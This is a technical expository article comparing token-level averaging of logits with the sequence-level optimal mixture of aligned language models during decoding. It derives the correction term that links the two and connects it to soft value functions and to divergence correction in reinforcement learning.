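# Token-level logit products versus sequence-level optimal mixtures in language model decoding

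## Two ways to combine language models: token by token or over whole responses

A language model generates text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. After a model's first training, developers usually align it, which means adjusting it so that its answers do well on an objective such as helpfulness, harmlessness or brevity. They can train a new model for a compromise between objectives, but each further compromise requires another training run. Combining models at decoding time avoids these extra runs. Developers train one model per objective, run the models side by side, and merge their predictions during generation. The user can then change the weight of each objective at will.

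The common way to combine language models is to average their scores for the next token at every step. The theory behind this practice, however, is about a weighted product of the probabilities that the models assign to whole responses. The two methods generally give different distributions over text.

### Prefixes, logits and the chain rule

A prefix $h$ is the prompt together with the tokens generated so far. At each prefix the model computes one number, a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these logits $b(v,h)$ into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by their sum:

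$$\pi(v\mid h)=\frac{e^{b(v,h)}}{\sum_u e^{b(u,h)}}.$$

Adding the same constant to every logit leaves the next-token probabilities unchanged. A response $y$ ends with a special end token, and by the chain rule its probability is the product of its next-token probabilities, $\pi(y)=\prod_t \pi(y_t\mid h_t)$. (The prompt is fixed throughout, so the notation omits it.) In *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo*, Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026) accordingly define a language model as a probability distribution over strings.

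Generating text from the model also requires a rule for choosing each token. Sampling draws each token at random according to its probability, so the finished response is an exact sample from the model's distribution over complete responses. Greedy decoding always takes the highest-scoring token. *Decoding as Optimisation on the Probability Simplex* (2026) describes greedy decoding as a next-token distribution with all its mass on one token.

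### Alignment as reward minus a penalty

Alignment methods start from a reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ and a reward $r(y)$ that scores complete responses. They look for a policy, which is simply a distribution over responses, that maximizes

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

The KL divergence is the average log ratio of two distributions' probabilities, taken under the first, and $\beta>0$ sets the strength of the penalty. A large $\beta$ keeps the policy close to the reference and limits what alignment can achieve. *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2024) explains that with a small $\beta$, the policy may overfit the reward and lose coherence, a failure known as reward hacking.

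This problem has an exact solution. Let $\pi^*(y)=\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}/Z_r$, where $Z_r$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Solving for $r$ and substituting it into the objective gives

$$J(\pi)=\beta\log Z_r-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*),$$

an identity that *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (2026) uses to settle the matter in one line. The first term does not depend on $\pi$. The divergence is never negative and vanishes only when $\pi=\pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the unique best policy. *EXACT* (2026) reaches the same formula with a Lagrange multiplier. Both derivations optimize over distributions on complete responses, and everything that follows inherits this.

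### The best policy for a weighted sum of rewards

Take several rewards $r_1,\dots,r_m$ and, for each, a specialist $\pi_i$ that is exactly optimal for it under the same reference and the same $\beta$. The user picks nonnegative weights $w_i$ that sum to one and wants the best policy for $r_w=\sum_i w_i r_i$. Up to factors that do not depend on $y$,

$$\prod_i \pi_i(y)^{w_i}\;\propto\;\prod_i\left(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r_i(y)/\beta}\right)^{w_i}=\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)^{\sum_i w_i}\,e^{\sum_i w_i r_i(y)/\beta}=\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r_w(y)/\beta}.$$

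The right-hand side is the optimum for $r_w$, apart from its normalizer. So the specialists' probabilities are enough to specify the policy that retraining on $r_w$ aims at, with no access to the rewards. The sequence-level mixture is this product, normalized once over all responses:

$$p(y)=\frac{1}{Z}\prod_i\pi_i(y)^{w_i},\qquad Z=\sum_{y'}\prod_i\pi_i(y')^{w_i}.$$

The reference model does not appear in the product because the weights sum to one. Otherwise, it appears with an exponent of one minus their sum, as Liu and colleagues show in an appendix.

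Even for models not trained on a reward, $p$ can be interpreted as a kind of consensus. A lemma in *KL-Regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) implies that, for any distribution $P$ over responses, $\sum_i w_i\,\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,\pi_i)=\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,p)-\log Z$, so $p$ is the distribution with the smallest weighted sum of KL divergences to the models.

The claim that $p$ is optimal for the combined reward is more fragile. According to Kurennoy, Yarullin and Reid (2026), in *Metropolis–Hastings Dominates Importance Resampling for Policy Composition*, it requires that the models share a tokenizer, assign positive probability to the same responses, and be exact optima for a common reference and $\beta$. Real specialists are only approximately optimal, and small errors in each can produce a large error in their product. The paper gives a construction with three possible responses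 and two equally weighted specialists. In one instance, each specialist gives the third response a probability of 1%, where the exact optimum would give it one in a million. Each specialist's KL divergence from its optimum is only about 0.09 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms). But each also gives the other's favourite response a probability of one in a million, so only the third response has a non-negligible probability under both. The product gives that response a probability of about 83%, compared with about five in a million for the product of the exact optima. Even perfect sampling from $p$ would not correct such errors, because they make $p$ itself differ from the ideal policy.

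### Averaging logits

Sampling from $p$ is hard because $Z$ is a sum over all possible sequences, and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens gives about $10^{470}$ sequences of length 100. Generating token by token does not help by itself, since computing the correct next-token probabilities of $p$ requires a sum over every possible continuation. Most methods for combining language models therefore merge next-token distributions instead, as Chan and colleagues observe. They call the result of normalizing at every step a local ensemble and the distribution over whole strings a global ensemble.

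For weighted products, the local version is the token-level product $q$. At each prefix it multiplies the models' next-token probabilities and renormalizes:

$$q(v\mid h)=\frac{1}{z(h)}\prod_i\pi_i(v\mid h)^{w_i},\qquad z(h)=\sum_v\prod_i\pi_i(v\mid h)^{w_i}.$$

The step normalizer $z(h)$ is a sum over the vocabulary only. Multiplying the step probabilities gives $q(y)=\prod_i\pi_i(y)^{w_i}/\rho(y)$, where the accumulated normalizer $\rho(y)$ is the product of the step normalizers along $y$.

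An example with three tokens shows that taking this product is the same as averaging logits. Suppose that at some prefix the first model has logits $(\ln 5,\ln 4,0)$ and the second has $(\ln 5,0,\ln 4)$. Softmax turns them into the probabilities $(0.5,0.4,0.1)$ and $(0.5,0.1,0.4)$. With equal weights, the averaged logits are $(\ln 5,\ln 2,\ln 2)$, and their softmax is $(5/9,2/9,2/9)$. If we start from the probabilities instead, the weighted products are $\sqrt{0.5\times0.5}=0.5$ for the first token and $\sqrt{0.4\times0.1}=0.2$ for each of the others. They sum to $z(h)=0.9$, and dividing by 0.9 gives $(5/9,2/9,2/9)$ again. Averaging the probabilities would give $(0.5,0.25,0.25)$, so the product assigns more probability to the token on which the models agree.

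This holds in general because each model's softmax denominator is the same for every token at a given prefix, so it cancels when $q$ renormalizes. Kurennoy and colleagues stress that it does not cancel in $z(h)$, which matters to anyone who needs that number. In the example, the exponentiated averaged logits sum to 9. Dividing that sum by the square root of each model's denominator, which is 10 for both, gives $z(h) = 0.9$.

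### How the approximation entered the literature

Two papers from 2024 derived the product over complete responses and then decoded token by token. They took different routes.

Liu and colleagues wanted to find a good penalty strength without training a model for every candidate value. In their method, decoding-time realignment (DeRa), they start from a reference model and one aligned model trained at strength $\beta$, and work out what the optimum at strength $\beta/\lambda$ would be. Changing the strength multiplies the exponent $r/\beta$ by $\lambda$, and $e^{r/\beta}$ is, up to a constant, the ratio of the aligned model's probabilities to the reference's. The new optimum is therefore a mixture over whole responses proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)^{1-\lambda}\,\pi^*(y)^{\lambda}$, which is the formula for $p$ with weights $1-\lambda$ and $\lambda$. Values of $\lambda$ above one are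 allowed and put a negative weight on the reference.

The derivation is exact up to this point. Because the normalizer over all sequences is intractable, the paper then introduces a "per-token approximation", which applies the same formula to next-token probabilities and normalizes at each step. A short proof shows that this rule equals a softmax of linearly combined logits. The proof covers only the arithmetic within a single step, so it does not show how closely the rule approximates the sequence-level mixture. The paper's authors did not expect DeRa to match a retrained model perfectly, only to correlate with it in task performance.

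The other route is multi-objective decoding (MOD), from *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2024). MOD covers a wider family of penalties than KL, but with the KL penalty its closed-form optimum is $p$. The normalizer is an obstacle here too, and the paper describes its exact computation as "nearly impossible". It replaces the sampling problem with a search for the single response that is most probable under the reference model among those with a weighted reward of at least some threshold $C$.

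The response that maximizes the unnormalized product $\prod_i\pi_i(y)^{w_i}$ solves this task for a suitable $C$. Let $C$ be the reward of that response. If another response had at least this reward and a higher reference probability, it would also have a larger product, which contradicts the maximization. The normalizer is not needed because dividing by a constant does not change which response maximizes the product. However, the maximization determines $C$, so a user cannot choose a threshold first and rely on the theorem to meet it.

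Searching all responses for the maximum is still infeasible, so the paper makes a second replacement, using greedy search instead. It states that this turns response-level decoding into token-level decoding "without much performance loss". At each step, MOD picks the token with the largest weighted product. The probability of the prefix is the same for all candidates, so this is the token with the highest averaged logit.

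None of the paper's theorems bounds the loss from that step. One theorem bounds the effect of imperfect specialists, in terms of the largest gap between a specialist's log probability and the ideal one on any response. But that theorem applies to $p$, the normalized product over complete responses, and MOD does not sample from $p$. The paper notes that MOD "does not yield a sampling policy", and its conclusion acknowledges that decoding a response-level distribution at the token level may degrade performance. The appendix gives the algorithm as a beam search, which keeps several of the best partial responses at each step, but the experimental settings specify a single beam.

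Later descriptions of MOD tend to be shorter. For instance, *Merge and Guide* (2025) describes it as a method that combines the logits of expert models, which is accurate about the procedure but omits the two replacements.

### Sampling, searching and greedy decoding

Drawing a sample from $p$, finding the most probable response under $p$, and decoding $q$ greedily are three different targets, though they are easy to confuse. They remain different even for a single model, where $p$ and $q$ are the same distribution.

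Suppose a model begins with token A with probability 0.6 and with B otherwise. After A it splits 55 to 45 between two endings, and after B there is only one ending. The three complete responses have probabilities 0.33, 0.27 and 0.40. Sampling returns each of them at those rates. The most probable response starts with B. Greedy decoding starts with A and ends at the response with probability 0.33, and it does so on every run. (A beam search with two beams would find the better one.)

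The identity for $J$ shows that when $p$ is the exact optimum, sampling from $p$ achieves the best objective value, while always returning the same response $y$ falls short of it by $\beta\log(1/p(y))$. In the example, the shortfall is about $0.92\beta$ for the most probable response and $1.11\beta$ for the greedy one. The most probable response is therefore the best choice if only one answer can be returned, but it does not solve the alignment problem that the product was derived from. For long responses, even the largest $p(y)$ may be tiny, which would make the shortfall larger.

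DeRa's only substitution is to sample from $q$ where the theory requires sampling from $p$. MOD first replaces sampling with a search and then replaces the search with greedy choices. A high reward for greedy MOD is evidence that the averaged logits lead to good responses. It is little evidence about the distance between $q$ and $p$, because greedy decoding of $q$ would miss most of $p$ even if the two distributions were identical.

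## Why the two distributions differ: the value of what comes next

Sampling from $q$ instead of $p$ replaces one normalization over all responses with a separate normalization at every step. The two distributions therefore differ only because of the step normalizers, which a decoder can record as it generates.

### An exact link between p, q and ρ

Multiplying $q(y)$ by the accumulated normalizer $\rho(y)$ recovers the weighted product for the whole response, and dividing by $Z$ then gives $p$:

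$$p(y)=\frac{q(y)\,\rho(y)}{Z},\qquad Z=\sum_y q(y)\,\rho(y)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim q}[\rho(y)].$$

Summing the first equation over all responses gives the second. Kurennoy and colleagues state both as a lemma and add that every step normalizer lies between zero and one. It is at most one because a weighted geometric mean never exceeds the weighted arithmetic mean of the same numbers, and the arithmetic means of the models' probabilities sum to one over the vocabulary. The normalizer equals one only at prefixes where all the models give the same next-token distribution.

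How far $z(h)$ falls below one measures how much the models disagree about the next token:

$$-\log z(h)=\sum_i w_i\,\mathrm{KL}\big(q(\cdot\mid h)\,\|\,\pi_i(\cdot\mid h)\big).$$

So $-\log\rho(y)$ adds up the disagreement along a response. Since $p(y)/q(y)=\rho(y)/Z$, the token-level product gives too much probability to responses with $\rho(y)<Z$, which are the ones where the models disagree most. Where the models disagree, every token has a small weighted product, because at least one model gives it a low probability. Normalizing at that step scales these products up until they sum to one, which removes the information that no token there is likely under all the models. The sequence-level mixture normalizes only once, over whole responses, so the small products still lower the response's probability.

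*PoEM* (2026), which composes existing policies to predict the outcome of reinforcement learning, treats its step-by-step decoder as an approximation for this reason. It notes that the two distributions are similar in special cases where the normalizers do not depend on the generated text.

### The next-token rule of the sequence-level mixture

The identity compares whole responses. To see where the decoder goes wrong during generation, we need the next-token probabilities of $p$. By definition, $p(v\mid h)$ is the total probability of all responses that begin with $h$ followed by $v$, divided by the total for all responses that begin with $h$. Each model's probability for a response splits into a factor for the prefix, a factor for the token $v$ and a factor for the rest. The prefix factors are the same in the numerator and the denominator, so they cancel. What remains is

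$$p(v\mid h)=\frac{H(hv)}{H(h)}\prod_i\pi_i(v\mid h)^{w_i},\qquad H(h)=\sum_{\text{rest}}\prod_i\pi_i(\text{rest}\mid h)^{w_i}.$$

Here $hv$ is the prefix with $v$ appended, and the sum runs over every way of completing $h$. The continuation factor $H(h)$ is the total weighted product mass of those completions. It obeys a backward recursion:

$$H(h)=\sum_v H(hv)\prod_i\pi_i(v\mid h)^{w_i},\qquad H(y)=1\ \text{for a finished response } y.$$

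In principle we could compute $H$ by starting from all the finished responses and working back one token at a time to the prompt, where $H$ equals $Z$. The token-level product is the same rule with every $H(hv)$ set to one. This is correct at the last position before a length limit, where any token finishes the response, but it is generally wrong earlier in the response.

Only the ratios between continuation factors matter for the choice of a token. For two candidates $u$ and $v$,

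$$\frac{p(u\mid h)}{p(v\mid h)}=\frac{q(u\mid h)}{q(v\mid h)}\cdot\frac{H(hu)}{H(hv)}.$$

If the models will disagree heavily later whichever token is chosen now, $H$ is small for both candidates and this choice may still be correct. The decoder errs when one token leads to more disagreement than the other.

Rewriting the recursion in terms of $q$ gives $H(h)=z(h)\,\mathbb{E}_{v\sim q(\cdot\mid h)}[H(hv)]$. Unrolling this shows that $H(h)$ is the average, over continuations sampled from $q$, of the product of the step normalizers $z$ from $h$ to the end of the response. The correct choice of next token therefore depends on later normalizers, which the decoder has not yet computed. Even looking one step ahead would require running every model on every candidate $v$ to compute $z(hv)$.

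None of this means that $p$ is somehow unsuited to generation one token at a time. A distribution that scores complete sequences and normalizes once is an energy-based model, and $p$ is one. Blondel, Sander and colleagues (2025), in *Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models*, establish a one-to-one correspondence between energy-based models and autoregressive ones, which generate token by token. For $p$, the corresponding autoregressive model has the logits $\sum_i w_i\log\pi_i(v\mid h)+\log H(hv)$. Averaging the models' logits supplies the first term, up to a constant that does not matter, and leaves out the second. (A similar term appears when a single model's sequence probabilities are raised to a power. *Explore Broadly, Reason Sharply* (2026) calls it the powered continuation mass.)

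### A two-token example

For example, two models might each have a weight of 1/2 and generate responses of two tokens. Both models give the first tokens a and b a probability of 0.5 each. After a, both give the endings x and y a probability of 0.5 each. After b, the first model gives x and y probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, while the second gives them 0.1 and 0.9.

At the first step the models agree, so $z=1$ and the token-level product picks a half the time. After a, the normalizer is again one. After b, each ending has the weighted product $\sqrt{0.9\times0.1}=0.3$, so $z=0.6$. These are the last tokens, so the continuation factors are $H(\text{a})=1$ and $H(\text{b})=0.6$, and

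$$p(\text{a})=\frac{0.5\times1}{0.5\times1+0.5\times0.6}=\frac{0.5}{0.8}=0.625.$$

The probability of $a$ under the sequence-level mixture is 62.5%. The denominator, 0.8, is $Z$, which equals the average of $\rho$ under $q$ by the identity.

| Response | Model 1 | Model 2 | $q$ | $\rho$ | $p$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a x | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.3125 |
| a y | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.3125 |
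| b x | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.6 | 0.1875 |
| b y | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.6 | 0.1875 |

The only wrong probabilities are those of the first token, where the two models agree perfectly. At the step where the models disagree, $q$ and $p$ have the same even split. Inspecting the models' predictions for the first token would not reveal the error, because the disagreement that should have changed the first token's probabilities comes one token later.

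Kurennoy and colleagues use nearly the same example. Their models agree after one first token and give 0.9 to opposite endings after the other, so the continuation factors are again 1 and 0.6. But both models give the disagreement branch a probability of 5/8 and the agreement branch 3/8. Since $3/8\times1=5/8\times0.6$, the sequence-level mixture gives the two first tokens equal probability, while the token-level product picks the disagreement branch 62.5% of the time. In both examples the correction multiplies the odds of the agreement branch by $1/0.6$, or 5/3. Their version makes it easier to see that the two distributions can rank the first tokens differently. If the models gave the disagreement branch 55% instead, $q$ would favour that branch, whereas $p$ would give the agreement branch about 58%. Greedy decoding of the averaged logits would then always take the disagreement branch,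 even though it is less likely under $p$.

Chan and colleagues found the same pattern in a real language model. They gave GPT-2 two prompts, "My favorite physicist is" and "My favorite author is", and looked for completions that suit both. They generated 200 completions with a beam search guided by the token-level product, then scored each one under both the token-level and the sequence-level product. The token-level product gave relatively too much probability to completions such as "a great guy." and too little to "Carl Sagan." They then compared both sets of scores with the probabilities GPT-2 assigns after the prompt "My favorite physicist and author is". The correlation was 0.958 for the sequence-level scores and 0.090 for the token-level scores, the latter not distinguishable from zero.

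Their explanation is that the token-level product favours generic early tokens such as "a", which are likely under both prompts, over completions that are likely as a whole. In the identity, all completions share the first-step normalizer, so the extra probability of "a great guy." must come from lower normalizers after the first token. Disagreement between the prompts may not be the only reason these are lower. As described, the experiment multiplies the two probabilities, which gives each a weight of one instead of one half. With these weights, the normalizer is low wherever the next token is uncertain, even if both prompts give identical predictions, and there are many ways to continue after "a" but few after "Carl". The experiment is good evidence that the two products can rank completions very differently, but it uses a single pair of prompts and doesn't isolate the effect of disagreement.

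### The continuation factor as a value function

So far the models could be any language models. Now suppose that each is exactly optimal for its own reward $r_i$, and that all share the same reference and $\beta$. Then $H$ can also be interpreted in terms of the rewards available from each prefix.

For a reward $r$, the soft value of a prefix is

$$V(h)=\beta\log\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid h)}\big[e^{r(y)/\beta}\big],$$

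where the average is over the reference model's completions of $h$. For a finished response, this is simply the reward. For an unfinished one, it is the highest expected reward, minus the KL penalty for the remaining tokens, that any way of continuing can achieve. (This follows from applying the identity for $J$ in the previous section to the completions of $h$.) The word "soft" refers to the log of an average of exponentials, which behaves like a smoothed maximum when $\beta$ is small.

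Let $V_i$ be the soft value for $r_i$ and $V_w$ the soft value for the combined reward $r_w$. The probability that specialist $i$ assigns to the rest of a response is

$$\pi_i(\text{rest}\mid h)=\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\text{rest}\mid h)\,e^{(r_i(y)-V_i(h))/\beta}.$$

Taking the weighted product of these and summing over all completions gives

$$H(h)=e^{-\sum_i w_iV_i(h)/\beta}\sum_{\text{rest}}\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\text{rest}\mid h)\,e^{r_w(y)/\beta}=e^{\left(V_w(h)-\sum_i w_iV_i(h)\right)/\beta},$$

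or, after taking logs,

$$\beta\log H(h)=V_w(h)-\sum_i w_i V_i(h).$$

The right-hand side compares what a single compromise can achieve after $h$ with the average of what the specialists could achieve separately. It is never positive, because each $V_i(h)$ is the value of a continuation tailored to $r_i$ alone, whereas $V_w(h)$ is the value of one continuation shared by all the rewards. It is zero only when all the specialists would continue from $h$ in the same way.

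$H(h)$ has a similar interpretation for models that were not trained on a reward. Applying the previous section's lemma on reference models to the completions of $h$ shows that $-\log H(h)$ is the minimum, over all distributions on completions, of the weighted sum of KL divergences to the models. A low $H(h)$ therefore means that every way of finishing the response will conflict with at least one of the models.

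### What averaged logits contain

The token-level product may look short-sighted, but it does contain a good deal of information about the future. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, treat text generation as a decision process in which the state is the prefix, the action is the next token, and the next state is certain, because appending a token to a prefix has only one possible result. They show that the logits of an optimal policy act as a Q-function, the standard name in reinforcement learning for the total future reward that follows an action. When the reward arrives only at the end of the response, their equations imply that

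$$\beta\log\frac{\pi_i(v\mid h)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(v\mid h)}=V_i(hv)-V_i(h).$$

The right-hand side is the advantage of token $v$, or how much it raises or lowers the soft value. Each specialist's next-token probabilities therefore already account for that specialist's own reward over every possible continuation.

A small demonstration in the same paper suggests that this carries over to trained models, at least roughly. Rafailov and colleagues trained a model with direct preference optimization, which learns from comparisons between whole answers and receives no feedback on individual tokens. They then took a correct summary of a post about a job offer and introduced two errors, changing the salary from 38,000 to 250,000 and the position from entry-level to management. The log ratios of individual tokens changed mainly at the wrong salary and the wrong position. This is a qualitative result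 from one representative summary, and a trained model's log ratios only estimate the true advantages.

Averaging the logits adds up these advantages with the user's weights. The terms $V_i(h)$ are the same for every candidate token, so they disappear in the normalization, and the two next-token rules become

$$q(v\mid h)\propto\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(v\mid h)\,e^{\sum_i w_iV_i(hv)/\beta},\qquad p(v\mid h)\propto\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(v\mid h)\,e^{V_w(hv)/\beta}.$$

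The token-level product uses the average of the values where it should use the value of the averaged reward. The two exponents differ by $\log H(hv)$. Averaged logits therefore leave out the value lost by having to satisfy all the rewards with a single continuation.

The two-token example fits this description if we set $\beta=1$ and let the reference give each of the four responses a probability of 0.25. The first specialist is then optimal for a reward of 0 on both responses that start with a, $\ln 1.8\approx0.59$ on "b x" and $\ln 0.2\approx-1.61$ on "b y". The second has the last two rewards swapped. For each specialist alone, the soft value after b is $\ln(0.5\times1.8+0.5\times0.2)=0$, the same as after a, because the specialist can mostly produce the ending with the higher reward. But the combined reward is $\ln 0.6\approx-0.51$ for both endings after b, so the correct value of b is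 $-0.51$, while the average of the two specialists' values is still 0.

In this example $q$ gives every response a probability of 0.25, so it is identical to the reference model. The token-level combination has lost everything the two specialists learned from their rewards. The sequence-level mixture still favors a, which is the only preference the two rewards jointly support.

Dividing the weighted product by $\rho(y)$ is equivalent to adding $-\beta\log\rho(y)$ to the combined reward, so the token-level product $q$ is the exact optimum for $r_w(y)-\beta\log\rho(y)$. The added term is never negative, and it grows with the specialists' disagreement along the response. Sampling from $q$ therefore optimizes the combined reward plus an unwanted bonus for passing through places where the specialists disagree.

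The same distinction matters for methods that use log ratios to judge unfinished text. *W2S-AlignTree* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a small aligned model and its reference to guide a tree search over a larger model's outputs. It treats the log ratio of a prefix, $\beta\log\big(\pi^*(h)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(h)\big)$, as the value of that prefix. By the advantage formula, this ratio is $V(h)$ minus the soft value of the prompt. With one aligned model, the method is sound in theory, because the soft value of the prompt is a constant that does not affect comparisons between prefixes of the same prompt. With several specialists, however, the weighted sum of their log ratios would give $\sum_i w_iV_i(h)$ up to a constant, and a search guided by it would have the same bias as the averaged logits.

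### The exact correction from reinforcement learning

Robotics researchers met this problem several years before language model researchers did. Their policies maximize reward plus entropy (a measure of randomness) weighted by a temperature $\alpha$, which corresponds to $\beta$. The KL penalty fits this framework if $\beta\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(v\mid h)$ is included in each token's reward.

Haarnoja, Pong and colleagues (2018), in *Composable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, combined skills by averaging their Q-functions. For two optimal policies with equal weights and $\alpha=1$, they proved that the average $Q_\Sigma$ overestimates the true Q-function $Q^*$ of the combined task, but only by a limited amount:

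$$Q_\Sigma(s,a)\;\ge\;Q^*(s,a)\;\ge\;Q_\Sigma(s,a)-C^*(s,a).$$

The bound $C^*$ solves a recursion that, at each possible next state $s'$, adds the Rényi divergence of order 1/2 between the two policies to the largest $C^*$ over the actions available there. For language models, this divergence is $-2\log z$. Haarnoja and colleagues describe $C^*$ as the value of an adversary that seeks as much disagreement between the policies as possible. In the two-token example, the bound for b is $-2\ln0.6\approx1.02$, while the true overestimate is 0.51. The gap can be much wider in longer problems, because the bound is computed along the worst path while the true correction averages over paths.

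A second theorem limits how much worse the combined policy performs than the optimal one by adding up $C^*$ over the states the policy visits. Since $C^*$ at each state already includes future disagreement, this sum counts the same disagreement repeatedly, and the paper describes the bound as "likely quite loose". Even so, the combined policies worked well in the experiments. A robot arm that had learned separately to stack Lego blocks and to avoid an obstacle did both at once in all ten trials. With the stacking policy alone, it hit the obstacle every time and completed the stack in only 30% of trials. The two skills were largely compatible, and the theory predicts a small error in that case. The paper leaves open whether a correction for the bias could be derived.

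Hunt, Barreto and colleagues (2019), in *Composing Entropic Policies using Divergence Correction*, derived one, and it is exact. For $N$ optimal policies and weights that sum to one, their theorem states that

$$Q^*_w(s,a)=\sum_i w_iQ_i(s,a)-C_w(s,a),$$

where $C_w$ solves

$$C_w(s,a)=-\alpha\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\Big[\log\int\prod_i\pi_i(a'\mid s')^{w_i}\,e^{-C_w(s',a')/\alpha}\,da'\Big]$$

and $\gamma$ is a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. The proof starts from the weighted sum of Q-functions with a correction of zero and repeatedly applies soft Q-iteration, an update that is known to converge to the optimal Q-function. Each update leaves the weighted sum unchanged and changes only the correction, so the limit must have the stated form. The first update produces the disagreement one step ahead. For two policies with weights $b$ and $1-b$, this is $\alpha\gamma(1-b)$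 times the expected Rényi divergence of order $b$. Later updates bring in disagreement from further ahead.

For text, the formula becomes much simpler. The next state is certain, so the expectation over $s'$ disappears. The integral becomes a sum over the vocabulary. Responses have a finite length, so there is no need for discounting and $\gamma=1$. With $\alpha=\beta$, this leaves

$$e^{-C_w(h,v)/\beta}=\sum_{u}\prod_i\pi_i(u\mid hv)^{w_i}\,e^{-C_w(hv,u)/\beta},$$

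which is the recursion for $H$, with $C_w(h,v)=-\beta\log H(hv)$. Kurennoy and colleagues point out this correspondence in an appendix. It depends on the certainty of the next state. In a random environment, the expectation stays outside the logarithm, and the correction is no longer the log of a single sum over complete continuations.

Hunt and colleagues call the uncorrected method compositional "optimism" because it assumes that all the policies' returns can be achieved at the same time. In one of the tests they built to expose this, a point moves on a plane with three reward areas. The first area gives a reward of 1 on one task and 0 on the other, the second does the reverse, and the third gives 0.75 on both. With equal weights, the first two areas are worth 0.5 each and the third 0.75, so the third is the best destination. But each policy on its own heads for the area where its reward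 is 1, and these two areas lie in roughly the same direction. The policies therefore agree on the first moves and disagree only near the end, as in the two-token example. The uncorrected combination followed the two policies and performed poorly, while the corrected one went to the shared area. The uncorrected method also did badly with a simulated four-legged walker, but it did well in a grid world when the two tasks were compatible.

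The correction $C_w$ cannot be computed from the policies at the current state alone, so Hunt and colleagues trained a neural network to predict it for every weighting of two policies. They warn that this becomes significantly harder with more than two. They also tried learning the correction only at equal weights and scaling it by $4b(1-b)$ for other weightings. This scaling is exact only under strong assumptions, including Gaussian policies with equal variance, but it did almost as well as the full correction on every task they considered except the moving point.

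*Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues, 2024) provides the closest counterpart for language models. It studies targets of the form base model times a score for the complete text, and trains "twist functions" to predict how much of the target lies ahead of each prefix. The optimal twist function is a sum over completions that follows the same kind of backward recursion as $H$, and for a KL-regularized reward its logarithm is a soft value. If $q$ is the base model and $\rho$ is the score, the target is $p$, and the optimal twist for a prefix is, up to a constant, $H(h)$ times the normalizers from the steps already taken. A learned twist would therefore provide the term missing from the averaged logits, but it would require some new training, which combining models at decoding time was supposed to avoid.

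## When token-by-token combination is exact, and how the error grows when it is not

For some combinations of models, the missing term makes no difference, and sampling from their averaged logits is exactly the same as sampling from the sequence-level mixture. For others, the error is negligible on short responses and large on long ones. Both facts follow from the identity $p(y)=q(y)\rho(y)/Z$. We assume for now that the weights are nonnegative and sum to one. We also assume, as Kurennoy and colleagues do, that all the models allow the same tokens at every prefix, so that $q$ and $p$ can produce the same responses.

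### The condition for exactness

Token-by-token combination is exact if and only if the accumulated normalizer $\rho(y)$ is the same for every response $y$ that $q$ can produce. If $q=p$, the identity gives $\rho(y)=Z$ for all of these responses. Conversely, if $\rho(y)$ equals a constant $c$ for all of them, then $Z=\mathbb{E}_q[\rho]=c$, so $\rho(y)/Z=1$ and $p=q$.

The condition can also be stated for each prefix separately. Two distributions over responses are equal if and only if they have the same next-token probabilities at every reachable prefix. At a prefix $h$, the odds between two candidate tokens $u$ and $v$ under $p$ are their odds under $q$ times $H(hu)/H(hv)$. The next-token probabilities therefore match exactly when the continuation factor $H(hv)$ is the same for every possible next token $v$. This common value may differ between prefixes.

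Meng, Xie and Chen (2026), in *Depth-Entropy Guided Sampling for Training-Free LLM Reasoning*, prove the analogous condition for one model whose sequence probabilities are raised to a power $\alpha$. Sampling each token at temperature $1/\alpha$, which means multiplying the logits by $\alpha$, matches this power distribution only if the product of the step normalizers is the same constant for every sequence. They add that this fails whenever the normalizers depend on the prefix. That is a good rule of thumb but slightly too strong, because differences between normalizers can cancel. Suppose two models write three tokens. If the first token is a, they disagree about the second token with $z=0.6$ and agree about the third. If the first token is b, they agree about the second and disagree about the third, again with $z=0.6$. The normalizers depend on the prefix, yet $\rho=0.6$ for every response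 and the combination is exact. (For a single model, replace the disagreement with a fair coin toss and the agreement with a certain token.)

### Cases in which averaging logits is exact

If one model has a weight of 1 and the others have a weight of 0, both $p$ and $q$ equal that model. Identical models also give $z=1$ everywhere if their weights sum to one. If two identical models each have a weight of one, the product is the square of the model's probabilities. Adding the logits is then the same as sampling at half the temperature, and the condition of Meng and colleagues applies.

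Token-by-token combination is always exact when each response is a single token, such as a label or a yes-or-no verdict, because the only normalizer is the one at the prompt, which all responses share.

For the same reason, models that differ only in their first-token probabilities combine exactly, however large the difference. Suppose one model starts with "Yes" 99% of the time, the other starts with "No" 99% of the time, and the two agree on everything that follows either word. With equal weights, the first normalizer is $2\sqrt{0.99\times0.01}\approx0.2$, a disagreement of 1.6 nats. This normalizer is the same for every response, so it cancels.

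Disagreement at later positions cancels too if it depends only on the position and all responses have the same length. For example, suppose the reference model picks every token independently of the earlier ones, and each reward is a sum of scores for individual tokens. Then each specialist's next-token distribution is the same at every prefix, and so is the normalizer. The length must be fixed because longer responses would otherwise include more factors below one.

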